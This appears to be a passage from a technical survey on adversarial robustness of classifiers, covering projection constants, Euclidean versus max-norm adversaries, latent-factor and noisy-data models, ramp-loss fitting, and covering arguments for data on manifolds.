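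By the Kadets–Snobar theorem, every k-dimensional subspace V has a linear projection P with ‖P‖ at most √k, whatever the norm and the ambient dimension D. *Hyperplanes of finite-dimensional normed spaces with the maximal relative projection constant* (2014) gives the bound as the smaller of √k and √(D − k) + 1, so a projection of small norm also exists when k is close to D. Kobos (2025), in *Spaces with the maximal projection constant revisited*, describes a slightly better bound that Deręgowska and Lewandowska proved in 2023. It lowers the bound on ‖P‖ from 1.41 to 1.33 for k = 2, and from 4.47 to 4.34 for k = 20.

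The standard proof builds P out of Hahn–Banach extensions. The vectors in V of norm at most 1 form a convex set, and the largest ellipsoid inside this set defines a Euclidean length and an inner product on V. By a theorem of Fritz John, there are points u₁, u₂, … where the ellipsoid touches the boundary of the set, and positive numbers c₁, c₂, … that add up to k, such that

v = Σ cᵢ⟨uᵢ, v⟩uᵢ for every v in V.

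For each i, the linear function ⟨uᵢ, v⟩ has a maximum of 1 over vectors v in V of norm 1. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends each of these functions to a linear function fᵢ on all D dimensions without raising that maximum. The map P(x) = Σ cᵢfᵢ(x)uᵢ is then a projection onto V. The cᵢ sum to k, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the norm of P by √k.

According to *Projection constants for spaces of multivariate polynomials* (2022), Hermann König proved that no bound can improve on √k asymptotically. The worst cases already occur under the max-norm, because for each k, some subspace of an infinite-dimensional max-norm space has the largest possible factor, as Kobos notes. A non-linear map onto V would not improve this worst case, since *Lipschitz extension constants equal projection constants* proves that the best factor is the same for linear and non-linear maps.

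Some subspaces have projections with much smaller norms. Every line has a projection of norm 1, and so do the copied images, because block averaging never increases the max-norm. But *Finite-dimensional normed spaces without small-norm hyperplane projections* (2026) calls norm-1 projections "highly exceptional" for subspaces of more than one dimension. It proves that for every D ≥ 3 there is a norm in which every projection onto a (D − 1)-dimensional subspace lengthens some vector by at least a fixed factor greater than 1.

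These theorems come from functional analysis and are not about classifiers. Applied to robustness, they mean that if a k-dimensional classifier can withstand perturbations of size √k·ε within V, some linear projection makes it withstand perturbations of size ε in all D dimensions. The size it must withstand within V is 4.5ε for k = 20 and 14.7ε for the 216-dimensional subspace that captures 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the argument with safe points does not lose the factor of √k.

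### The ∞→2 norm of a projection

Many methods project inputs orthogonally and then rely on a classifier that is robust in Euclidean distance. To find out what max-norm budget such a method can withstand, we need to know how far a max-norm perturbation can move the projected point. If Π is the orthogonal projection onto V, its ∞→2 norm is

‖Π‖∞→2 = the largest Euclidean length of Πδ over all δ with max-norm at most 1.

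*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) points out that an adversary with a max-norm budget of ε can move every projected point by a Euclidean distance of ε‖Π‖∞→2, but no further. If a classifier withstands Euclidean perturbations of length r after the projection, the whole method therefore withstands max-norm perturbations of size r/‖Π‖∞→2.

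The ∞→2 norm also equals the largest sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of v, over all vectors v in V of Euclidean length 1. This is because the length of Πδ is the largest value of v·δ over the same vectors. For each v, the adversary can raise v·δ to that sum, as with the weights of a linear classifier.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) build robustness certificates on this norm in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* and note that it lies between √k and √D. It is at least √k because the average squared length of Πδ is exactly k when every entry of δ is +1 or −1 at random, and it is at most √D because δ is no longer than √D.

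The ∞→2 norm can be large even when k is small. If k coordinate axes span V, the norm is √k. It reaches its upper limit of √D if V contains a vector whose entries all have the same absolute value, such as a uniformly grey image. Photographs differ in overall brightness, so a subspace fitted to their pixels is likely to contain something close to a uniform image. Randomly oriented subspaces also have a norm near the upper limit, because the absolute values of the coordinates of a typical unit vector in one add up to about 0.8√D.

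A different representation of the same images can lower the ∞→2 norm. The 2019 paper uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. For each 1,024-coordinate colour channel of CIFAR-10, the researchers found a 200-dimensional subspace that holds more than 99% of the signal and has a norm between 19 and 21, within a possible range of 14 to 32. A uniform image has only one nonzero coordinate in this representation, so it no longer forces the norm up to 32. But the adversary's budget now limits the change to each wave pattern rather than to each pixel.

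The ∞→2 norm can be large even when max-norm robustness is not hard. When we repeat each of 100 coordinates 100 times to get 10,000, V contains the uniform image, so the norm is 100, yet the max-norm problem is exactly as hard as before. The norm is the product of two factors of ten. The first arises because copying multiplies the Euclidean length of the data by ten. The second is √k, because a max-norm perturbation of size 1 in k = 100 dimensions can have Euclidean length 10. On the line with one bright pixel, the ∞→2 norm is 71, although the best linear weights reduce the adversary's influence to 1.41ε.

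### Robustness to both norms at once

The best extension off V depends on the norm, so a classifier that works well for one norm may do badly for another. But Dobriban and colleagues proved that when the means of two Gaussian classes differ in only one coordinate, the same classifier is optimal against Euclidean and max-norm adversaries with the same budget.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that the best boundary between two classes on concentric spheres with radii r₁ < r₂ is different for Euclidean and max-norm perturbations. The best boundary against Euclidean perturbations is the sphere halfway between the two, (r₂ − r₁)/2 from each. The best boundary against max-norm perturbations is the set of points equally far from both spheres in the max-norm.

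To find one of these points, place a cube on top of the inner sphere so that its bottom face touches the north pole, and enlarge it until its upper corners reach the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both spheres in the max-norm. If Δ is half the side of the cube, an upper corner has D − 1 coordinates equal to Δ and a last coordinate equal to r₁ + 2Δ. Since the corner lies on the outer sphere,

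(D − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂².

Many coordinates contribute to the corner's Euclidean norm, so Δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√D. The centre of the cube is also a Euclidean distance Δ from the pole, so a Euclidean perturbation of length Δ is enough to reach the max-norm boundary. For radii of 1 and 3, Δ is 0.26 when D is 100 and 0.028 when D is 10,000. The Euclidean-optimal boundary is at a distance of 1 in both cases.

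The theorem concerns the most exposed points, such as the poles, where a single coordinate accounts for the vector's whole length. At a random point of the inner sphere, the length is spread over all the coordinates. The outward distance from such a point to the max-norm boundary is about 0.87 when D is large, and it does not shrink as D grows further. The 1/√D loss therefore applies to guarantees that must hold at every point, and the effect on robust risk, which averages over random inputs, can be much smaller.

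Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on the spheres to withstand max-norm perturbations, and these networks became less robust to Euclidean perturbations as the dimension rose. They see the same conflict between the two norms in earlier tests by Schott and colleagues. In those tests, a network that Madry and colleagues trained against max-norm attacks kept only 35% accuracy under Euclidean attacks, while Schott and colleagues' own model had 80% accuracy under Euclidean attacks and 8% under max-norm attacks. Schott and colleagues described Madry's network as overfitted to the max-norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell think it correctly learned a boundary that differs from the best Euclidean one.

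The spheres have intrinsic dimension k = D − 1, so the theorem does not separate the effect of k from that of D. If the spheres instead occupy only k + 1 of the D pixels and the other pixels are zero, the same calculation applies to those k + 1 pixels, and the distance at the poles shrinks as 1/√k, whatever D is.

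## Latent-factor models and data with noise off the subspace

So far the data have lain exactly on a linear subspace V. Real data may instead lie on a curved surface, or only near V, for example because a camera sensor adds a little noise to every pixel. Against a Euclidean adversary, faint off-subspace noise requires few extra examples if its total energy is small. Against a max-norm adversary, noise too faint to affect ordinary accuracy can make the number of examples needed grow with D again, at least for some learning methods.

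### Lifting a k-dimensional factor to D dimensions

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study data generated from k hidden numbers. These numbers form a vector z, the latent factor, and the learner sees only

x = φ(Wz),

where W is a D × k matrix of full rank and φ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate separately, with a slope of at least c > 0. If φ is the identity, the data lie on the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of W. Any other φ can bend this subspace into a curved surface. In their main model, z is Gaussian with unit variance around μ for one class and −μ for the other. In a second model, z is centred at zero and the probability of the positive label rises with a weighted sum of its entries, as in logistic regression.

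The boundary risk is the difference between robust risk and standard risk. It is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but the adversary can change that label.

The boundary risk of the best standard classifier depends on σ_min(W), the smallest nonzero singular value of W, which is the smallest factor by which W scales the length of a latent vector. When φ is the identity, this classifier recovers z from x by least squares and then checks which side of a flat boundary z lies on. A Euclidean perturbation of length ε moves the recovered z by at most ε/σ_min(W), so the adversary can only flip inputs whose z lies within that distance of the boundary. The density of z across the boundary is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, so the boundary risk is at most 0.4ε/σ_min(W). For other functions φ, the bound is larger by a factor of up to 1/c, because undoing φ can stretch the perturbation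 by that much.

For an ℓp adversary with p ≥ 2, a perturbation of size ε has a Euclidean length of at most εD^(1/2 − 1/p). Javanmard and Mehrabi therefore prove that the boundary risk of the best standard classifier vanishes as D grows if

εD^(1/2 − 1/p)/σ_min(W) → 0.

The lowest robust risk and the lowest standard risk then converge. No classifier's robust risk can be below the lowest standard risk, and the robust risk of the best standard classifier exceeds it only by that classifier's boundary risk. The best standard classifier is therefore also nearly optimal for robust risk.

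In the leading example, all singular values of W are equal and the noise in every coordinate of x has unit variance. Then σ_min(W) is √(D/k), and a Euclidean budget of ε acts like a budget of ε/√(D/k) on the latent factor. Enlarging an image by copying pixels fits this case. If μ has length 1 and ε is 1, the lowest standard risk is 16%. The exact-subspace formula gives a lowest robust risk of 50% when D = k, 31% when D = 4k and 18% when D = 100k.

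The gap closes because the signal gets longer as D grows, and a small k is not enough by itself. If the columns of W are orthonormal, σ_min(W) is 1 for every D and the gap stays open. A larger D also does not help against a max-norm adversary in the leading example, where the condition becomes ε√k → 0, which does not depend on D. Copied pixels show that the gap can persist at a fixed max-norm budget.

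The smallest singular value matters because the adversary can attack the weakest latent direction. For example, W might spread one latent factor over thousands of pixels and confine another to a single pixel. If the label depends on the second factor, the adversary can change the label by changing one pixel, however large D is. If the label depends only on the first factor, the weak direction may not reduce robustness, so the condition on σ_min(W) is sufficient but not necessary.

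### Other classifiers stay fragile

Javanmard and Mehrabi show that an individual classifier's ordinary and adversarial risks can differ even as the lowest achievable values of the two converge. Their example uses only the sign of the first coordinate of x. That coordinate has unit variance, so the adversary can flip a fixed share of the classifier's correct answers whatever k and D are. For ε = 1, their lower bound on the boundary risk works out to 26%. However, the classifier is poor, with an ordinary error that averages one half over the random choices of W and μ.

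An accurate classifier can still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations if it puts weight on directions orthogonal to V. When 99% of the weight vector's squared length lies in those directions, the adversary's budget in Javanmard and Mehrabi's bound for linear classifiers is effectively ten times larger than if the vector lay entirely in V.

Adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations removes these weights without knowledge of W, because the weights increase the adversary's shift but leave the clean outputs unchanged. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove this for any strictly decreasing loss and any number of training examples when φ is the identity. A classifier trained on few examples may have a high standard risk, but its robust risk will be hardly any higher. When the condition on σ_min(W) holds, robust learning therefore needs almost no more examples than ordinary learning in k dimensions.

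Simulations with D = 100 and 300 training examples also covered three non-linear functions φ. In all cases, the boundary risk of the adversarially trained linear classifier fell towards zero as k decreased from 100 to 1. One of these functions, the hyperbolic tangent, flattens out for large inputs and so violates even the assumption about the slope.

They tested the theory on images of zeros and sixes generated by models fitted to MNIST. The models are mixtures of Gaussians with different numbers of latent dimensions, including 1, 10 and 100. Because the models are known, the best standard classifier is also known. An attack on one generated six from each of three models succeeded at a Euclidean budget of 22.6 with one latent dimension, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. At a budget of 12, the boundary risk over 1,000 test images fell to zero as the number of latent dimensions decreased. They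 designed the attacks against a neural network and applied them to the best standard classifier, so attacks aimed directly at that classifier might succeed with smaller budgets.

The fitted models also include independent noise in every pixel, which moves the images off the low-dimensional surface. Javanmard and Mehrabi considered this noise negligible because its estimated variance was extremely small. Whether such noise is negligible for a learner depends on the adversary's norm and the learning method.

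### The cost of off-subspace noise for the signed mean

To isolate the effect, let V be the first coordinate axis and put the two class means at m and −m on it. Every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise of variance T/D, so the total noise energy is T. The learner again uses the signed mean of n examples as its weights w. The first weight is close to m, and each of the others is pure noise with standard deviation √(T/(Dn)).

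The average robust margin is the classifier's average output, signed so that positive means correct, minus the largest shift the adversary can cause. For a linear classifier and Gaussian noise, the robust error is below one half exactly when this margin is positive. The average signed output is about m², and the adversary's shift depends on the norm used to bound the perturbation.

**Euclidean adversary.** The shift is ε times the length of w, or about ε√(m² + T/n). The margin is positive when

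n > ε²T/(m²(m² − ε²)).

If ε is a fixed fraction of m, this is of order T/m². At n = T/m², the noise in the weights has the same length as the signal. The ambient dimension D does not appear because only the total energy matters.

**Max-norm adversary.** The shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A Gaussian variable's average absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the D noisy weights together contribute about √(2TD/(πn)). The margin is positive when

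n > (2/π) · ε²TD/(m²(m − ε)²).

For fixed T, the number of examples needed is now proportional to D. Substituting m = √D and T = D^(3/2), the values from the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, gives their figure of ε²√D, up to a constant.

With m = 1, ε = 0.25, T = 1 and D = 10,000, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, one hundredth of the signal. The table compares the adversary's shift with the average output of 1.

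| Examples | Euclidean shift | Max-norm shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 707 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

One example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because the noise in a new input changes the output by only about 0.01. One example is also enough for robustness to the Euclidean adversary, but robustness to the max-norm adversary requires about 700.

These figures are for fixed T. If each new coordinate instead adds the same amount of noise, as might happen with a larger sensor, T grows in proportion to D. The Euclidean requirement then grows as D and the max-norm requirement as D².

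When V has k dimensions and the noise inside it has standard deviation σ, the squared length of the error in w is (σ²k + T)/n. For a Euclidean adversary, off-subspace noise therefore acts roughly like T/σ² additional intrinsic dimensions. With k = 20, σ = 1 and D = 3,072, off-subspace noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate adds the equivalent of about eight dimensions, and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 31.

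All this assumes the noise is the same in both classes. If one class has almost no noise off V and the other has more, the best standard classifier can separate them by checking whether an input lies off V, and a tiny perturbation changes its prediction. Dobriban and colleagues describe an earlier result of this kind for two Gaussian classes with different covariances. As the smallest variance of one class tends to zero, almost all of its points lie close to the best standard boundary.

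### Discarding small weights

The signed mean needs about 700 examples, but other methods can need fewer. In this case, after one training example, the largest of the 10,000 noisy weights is only about 0.04, while the signal weight is about 1. A learner that sets every weight below 0.1 to zero therefore keeps only the first coordinate. The max-norm adversary can then shift the output by only 0.25, so one example is enough.

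More generally, a cutoff can separate signal from noise once the number of examples n is of order T log D/(Dm²). If the noise per coordinate stays fixed as coordinates are added, the n needed grows only as log D.

Dan and colleagues' method chooses the cutoff from the adversary's budget. It estimates the mean and covariance of the data, subtracts from the mean the allowed perturbation that brings it closest to the origin, with distance measured relative to the noise, and uses the result in the classifier. With equal noise in every coordinate and a max-norm adversary, this shrinks the estimated mean the way the best linear classifier shrinks the true mean (see the previous section). In the example, it removes all the noisy weights.

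They compared this method with the signed mean in 50 dimensions, where every coordinate of the class mean except the first was exactly as large as the adversary's budget. As the number of examples rose, the signed mean's excess robust risk levelled off, as expected, while the subtraction method's kept falling.

Small weights are safe to discard only if the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates. Dan and colleagues illustrate this with two class means of length 6, unit noise and a max-norm perturbation budget of 6/√D. If the mean lies in one coordinate, the best robust error is far below one in a million for large D. If it is spread evenly over all coordinates, each entry equals the budget, so no classifier does better than guessing. The best ordinary error is the same in both cases. Their general guarantee, an excess risk of order D/n, must cover both kinds of mean.

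Max-norm adversarial training also favours weight vectors with few nonzero entries. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, analyse this for predicting a number from D inputs, only s of which matter, using n examples, where n is smaller than D. The adversary adds ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients to each prediction error. Training therefore penalises that sum, much like the LASSO, a standard method for selecting a few relevant inputs. They prove that the squared prediction error is of order (s log D)/n, provided that the inputs are not too strongly correlated. Raising D from 10,000 to a million increases this bound by only half.

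No method can improve on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor. However, the theorem does not establish robustness at a fixed budget, because the error is measured on clean inputs and the budget used in training shrinks roughly as √(log D/n).

### Ramp-loss fitting and pure-noise coordinates

Many learners choose weights by minimising a loss, which affects how much weight they give to noise. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) compares one such method with the signed mean under a Euclidean adversary. The data have k signal coordinates with noise of standard deviation σ, and D − k coordinates of pure noise with standard deviation τ. The learner does not know which coordinates carry signal.

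The ramp loss depends on an example's robust margin, which is the model's output, signed to be positive when correct, minus the amount the adversary can shift it. The loss is 1 if this margin is zero or negative, 0 once the margin reaches a chosen width, and falls linearly in between. Wang and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector because otherwise the learner could increase the margins just by scaling up the weights.

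With unlimited data, the best classifier gives no weight to the pure-noise coordinates. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any classifier close enough to the optimum, setting its weights on these coordinates to zero lowers the risk by at least a constant times the squared length of those weights. This holds even when τ is zero, provided that ε is positive and some classifier using only the signal coordinates has a risk below one half.

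With finite data, the fitted classifier does give weight to noise. Their benchmark has one signal coordinate with class means at ±2 and σ = 1, 32 noise coordinates with τ = 0.15, a budget of 0.25, and weight length and ramp width both equal to 1. For large n, the variance of the weights on the noise coordinates is 28 times that of the signed mean scaled to the same length. This figure is the product of two factors:

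- Only examples on the sloping part of the ramp influence the fit. These are 18.7% of the data, which multiplies the variance by 5.4.
- The risk is flatter in the noise directions than in a direction with noise of standard deviation σ. Moving weight to a quiet noise coordinate loses some signal but also reduces the noise in the output, so the loss corrects sampling errors there less strongly. This multiplies the variance by another 5.2.

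In 100 simulated datasets of 8,192 examples each, the measured ratio was 26.6. With a single signal coordinate, the excess robust error of ramp fitting is larger than that of the signed mean by the same factor of 28 in the limit. The excess falls as 1/n, so ramp fitting eventually needs about 28 times as many examples to get equally close to the optimum.

The absolute error is small in this benchmark. The squared length of the noise weights is about 0.18/n for the signed mean (T/(m²n) with T = 0.72) and 5.05/n for ramp fitting. At 8,192 examples, the ramp-fitting value is 0.0006 of the squared length of the whole weight vector. Lowering τ reduces both errors but worsens the ratio between the methods.

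The factor of 28 comes from the loss function and the limit on the weights, not from training for robustness. The predicted ratio was 70 when Wang and colleagues trained without an adversary and 14 when the adversary had a budget of 0.5, so in these settings a stronger adversary reduced the inefficiency.

Their formulas describe what happens as n grows while D, k and the noise levels stay fixed, so they do not establish how the number of samples needed scales with D. Wang and colleagues leave the case of growing dimension as an open question.

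If the ramp is wide enough, the ordering reverses and ramp fitting has lower excess robust error than the signed mean. A wider ramp lets more examples influence the fit and makes the risk more sharply curved in the noise directions. In the benchmark, the predicted ratio of ramp fitting's excess to the signed mean's falls from 28 at width 1 to 3.3 at width 2, and reaches 1 at a width of about 3.98. At width 5, ramp fitting's simulated excess was 5% lower than the signed mean's. With four signal coordinates instead of one, its predicted excess at width 5 is 4% higher than the signed mean's, because ramp fitting still estimates the direction within the signal coordinates less precisely.

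Corrupted training data can also reverse the ordering, even at width 1. Wang and colleagues shifted every noise coordinate of 5% of the training examples by 40 noise standard deviations, in a direction that depended on the label. On clean data with the usual adversary, ramp fitting then had about 1/190 of the signed mean's excess risk. The shifted examples pull the signed mean towards the noise coordinates no matter how many examples it averages, whereas each example's ramp loss is at most 1. When 10% of the labels were flipped instead, the signed mean stayed ahead by a factor of 20.

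## Curved manifolds, codimension and covering arguments

On a linear subspace, an adversary gains nothing against the best classifier by leaving the subspace, because the midpoint of two data points is also in the subspace. This argument fails on a curved manifold. Even there, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is guaranteed to be robust with a number of examples that depends on k and not on D. There are D − k directions off the manifold with no training data in them, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell made the best-known case, in 2018, that this codimension increases the number of examples needed. However, the codimension appears in their theorems only for learners whose guarantee stops at a fixed distance from each training example.

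### The tube around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that each class lies on its own k-dimensional manifold and that these manifolds do not touch. The adversary may move any point of the data manifold by up to ε. To resist every such attack, a classifier must be correct on the whole tubular neighbourhood, the set of all points within ε of the data manifold. This tube has D dimensions even though the manifold has only k, just as the insulation around a thin wire is a solid body.

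This requirement is stricter than low robust risk because one error anywhere in the tube counts as failure, no matter how rare the inputs near it are.

The decision axis is the set of points that are equally close to two or more classes and no closer to any other. As a decision boundary, it stays as far from every class as possible. For two equal circles side by side, it is the straight line midway between them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the reach of the decision axis, written r here, as its smallest distance from the data. This is half the smallest gap between two classes. If ε is below r, the tubes of different classes do not overlap and the decision axis classifies all of them correctly, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. The remaining question is how many examples a learner needs to find one.

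In covering arguments, the sample cost depends on how densely the examples must cover the manifold. A δ-cover is a finite set of points such that every point of the manifold is within δ of at least one of them. For a k-dimensional manifold, the size of the smallest δ-cover grows as (1/δ)^k. For example, a grid of about 50 points is a 1-cover of a square with side length 10, whether the square lies in three dimensions or in 3,072. Random sampling typically needs more points than a grid by a logarithmic factor, because some regions receive several examples before others receive any.

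### Nearest neighbours and balls

The 2018 paper compares the nearest-neighbour classifier with a simplified model of adversarial training. This second learner gives the correct label to every point within distance r of a training example, and may give any label elsewhere. For any manifold, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that

- the nearest-neighbour classifier is correct on the whole tube if the training examples form a δ-cover with δ ≤ 2(r − ε);
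- the ball-based learner is correct on the whole tube if they form a δ-cover with δ ≤ r − ε.

Both proofs use the triangle inequality. A point q in the tube of one class is within ε of that class's manifold, and therefore within ε + δ of one of the class's training examples. The classes are at least 2r apart, so every other class is at least 2r − ε from q. The nearest neighbour has the right label if ε + δ is at most 2r − ε, which gives the first condition. For the ball-based learner, q must be within r of an example, so ε + δ must be at most r.

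Neither condition contains D. If noise moves the training examples off the manifold by up to τ, the first condition tightens to δ ≤ 2(r − ε) − τ. Independent noise of total energy T moves an example by about √T, so under Euclidean perturbations only the total energy matters, as it did for the signed mean.

The conditions allow the nearest-neighbour classifier twice the δ, which can reduce the number of examples by a factor of 2^k. To show that a gap of this kind can be real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put the two classes on parallel k-dimensional cubes a distance of 2 apart, so that r = 1. Because the cubes are flat, they could use Pythagoras instead of the triangle inequality. A point in the tube is then at most √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest example of its class. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε), and the ball-based learner needs δ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The first of these is larger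 by a factor of 2/√(1 + ε), so the ball-based learner needs about

2^k/(1 + ε)^(k/2)

times as many examples. This is at least 2^(k/2), or about 1,000 when k is 20. In a follow-up paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, state the bound only up to a constant factor. That is the safer form, because the size of the smallest cover is only approximately proportional to δ^(−k).

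The codimension has no effect on this gap. The table gives the approximate number of examples per class for two squares with sides of length 10, using grids. The numbers are the same for every D from 3 upwards.

| Budget ε | Nearest neighbour | Ball-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 125 | 263 |
| 0.99 | 1,250 | 2,513 |

### Where the codimension enters

The balls in this comparison have radius r, which is larger than the budget ε. In practice, people usually train with the same budget that they want the classifier to withstand, so the balls have radius ε. For this case, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the balls around n training examples cover a share of the tube's volume of at most order

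n · (2π/(D − k))^(k/2) · ε^k/vol(M),

where vol(M) is the k-dimensional volume of the data manifold. For fixed n, this share tends to zero as the codimension grows.

The proof compares the total volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. The balls' total volume is at most n times that of one D-dimensional ball. The tube's volume is at least the manifold's volume times that of a (D − k)-dimensional ball, because each point of the manifold is surrounded by such a ball in the off-manifold directions. As D grows, the volume of the D-dimensional ball shrinks relative to that of the (D − k)-dimensional one. With 50 examples on the 10 × 10 square and ε = 1, the balls cover at most 26% of the tube when D is 12 (codimension 10), and at most 0.1% when D is 3,072.

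By a related theorem, the number of unit balls needed to cover the unit tube around a flat k-dimensional cube grows at least as fast as (D − k)^(k/2). Covering the tube around the square in 3,072 dimensions takes at least 48,900 balls, while covering the square itself takes about 50. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note the similarity to the √D result of Schmidt and colleagues, but describe their own argument as geometric and the earlier one as statistical.

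The number is so large because the balls have exactly the same radius as the tube. A point at distance 1 directly above a point p of the square is farther than 1 from every other point of the square, so the only unit ball centred in the square that contains it is the one centred at p. No finite number of balls centred on training examples in the square can therefore cover the tube, even in three dimensions. The figure of 48,900 applies to balls centred anywhere in space. When the tube is slightly thinner than the balls, the dependence on D disappears. According to the table, 2,513 unit balls centred on the square cover its tube of radius 0.99, whatever D is.

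These figures are compatible because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional tube lies near its surface. With 3,070 off-manifold directions, the tube of radius 0.99 contains only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the unit tube's volume. A learner can therefore leave nearly all of the tube's volume uncovered and still be robust to every perturbation up to 99% of the intended budget.

Discussions of codimension often treat these results as one. The gap between the two learners is exponential in k and does not depend on the codimension. The growth with D comes from using balls with the same radius as the tube. Unlike the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, this growth does not apply to every learning algorithm, since the nearest-neighbour classifier avoids it.

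### Behaviour outside the balls

The ball-based learner is a worst case because it may give any label to a point outside the balls. Actual learning algorithms extrapolate in particular ways. For example, on the two parallel squares, a support vector machine trained on one pair of directly opposite examples places its boundary midway between the squares. This boundary is correct on both tubes for every ε below 1 and every D, although the balls around the two examples cover almost none of the tubes.

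How well an algorithm extrapolates can depend on details of the optimisation. In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Khoury (2020) analysed a least-squares problem in which the first input coordinate equals the label. Two more coordinates are always 1, and each example also has a few nonzero coordinates that no other example shares, so the number of coordinates grows with the number of examples. As both numbers grow, the classifier found by plain gradient descent has Euclidean robustness approaching 1 and max-norm robustness approaching ¼.

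Adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient, instead give every coordinate they use a weight of the same size. Khoury proved that the robustness of the solution these methods find tends to zero. By his formulas, with 100 examples of each class, a Euclidean perturbation of length 0.13 or a max-norm perturbation of 0.005 is enough to change a correct answer. The example is extreme, because this solution also labels every new input positive.

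Neural networks do appear to label points far from the data almost arbitrarily. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in about ten by the same measure. This alone does not establish that the network errs close to the data, because a nearest-neighbour classifier also assigns every noise image to some class and can still be correct on the whole tube.

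### Experiments on circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell created two datasets in which they could raise D while keeping k and the density of the examples fixed. One is a pair of concentric circles with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 random training examples on each. The other is a pair of parallel squares with sides of length 20, placed 2 apart. In both cases r is 1. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons and averaged the results over 20 runs.

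On the circles, networks trained without an adversary became steadily less robust to Euclidean attacks as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled essentially all of the attacked inputs correctly, but the attacks were designed for the networks. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes whether an error exists within the budget from whether a given attack can reach it. Attacks designed for another model test only whether those attacks can reach an error. For the circles, the covering theorem can show that no error exists within the budget. With 1,000 random points, the largest gap on the outer circle is typically about 0.14, so the theorem guarantees that the nearest-neighbour classifier withstands budgets up to roughly 0.96.

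Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the angle between the attacks on the circle networks and the normal space, the set of directions perpendicular to the manifold at a point. Nearly all attacks were within 20 degrees of it and most were within 10, so they concluded that adversarial perturbations are well aligned with the normal directions. The table adds the share of random directions that would also fall within 10 degrees.

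| Codimension | Attacks within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In codimension 500, almost any direction passes this test, and the attacks pass it slightly less often than random directions. The alignment is far above chance in codimension 1, but there the only normal direction is along the radius, and any accurate classifier has its boundary in that direction, between the two circles. Codimension 10 gives the clearest evidence that attacks tend to point in normal directions.

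The experiment on the squares tested adversarial training with a Euclidean budget of 1. The training examples formed a grid, and the test inputs were the centres of the grid cells, the points farthest from any example. With 450 examples, which form a 1-cover of the two squares, attacks succeeded at budgets below 1 and needed smaller budgets as the codimension rose. Denser grids of 1,682 examples (a 0.5-cover) and 6,498 examples (a 0.25-cover) improved robustness, particularly in low codimension. Adversarial training on even the densest grid was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 examples, which made no errors at any budget or codimension tested.

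This comparison favours the nearest-neighbour classifier. The paper describes the two squares as sharing the same grid, so every training example has a counterpart directly opposite, and the nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closer square. A single opposite pair of examples would have worked as well as 450, so the perfect score does not test the covering condition.

The results for adversarial training do not follow from the covering theorems either. If the network had been correct throughout every unit ball, the 0.25-cover would have guaranteed robustness at the test inputs up to a budget of 0.97 in every codimension. In the follow-up, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reported that much denser sampling did not notably improve the results in high codimension. Training therefore probably failed to make the network correct even inside the balls.

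A two-dimensional version of the experiment supports this explanation. The network withstood the attack used in training but was less robust to two others. Its gradients were close to zero around the data and ran along the squares just off the data, which weakened the training attack. The other two attacks do not depend on the size of the gradient and reached the boundary more easily. At least part of the loss of robustness may therefore come from the training attack rather than a shortage of examples.

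On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier did well against attacks computed for other models. At a max-norm budget of 0.5, it kept 78% accuracy on perturbed images that reduced the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues to 0%. An attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it but not the network. Some of the resulting images had begun to look like other digits.

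### Training on Voronoi cells

The follow-up paper replaces the balls in adversarial training with Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a training example contains all points closer to that example than to any other. On a densely sampled manifold, nearby examples limit the cell along the manifold. In the normal directions, it can extend about halfway to the next class, so the cells are long and thin and point off the manifold. Together they fill the tube without overlapping. The method doesn't require choosing a budget, because each cell adapts to the local distance between classes.

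During training, the adversary searches each example's cell for the point with the highest loss. Finding the exact boundary of a cell is slow, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell took gradient steps from the example and stopped when the next step would have brought the point closer to an example of another class than to the original example. They checked only the ten nearest examples from each other class and ignored examples of the same class, so the region they searched was larger than the cell.

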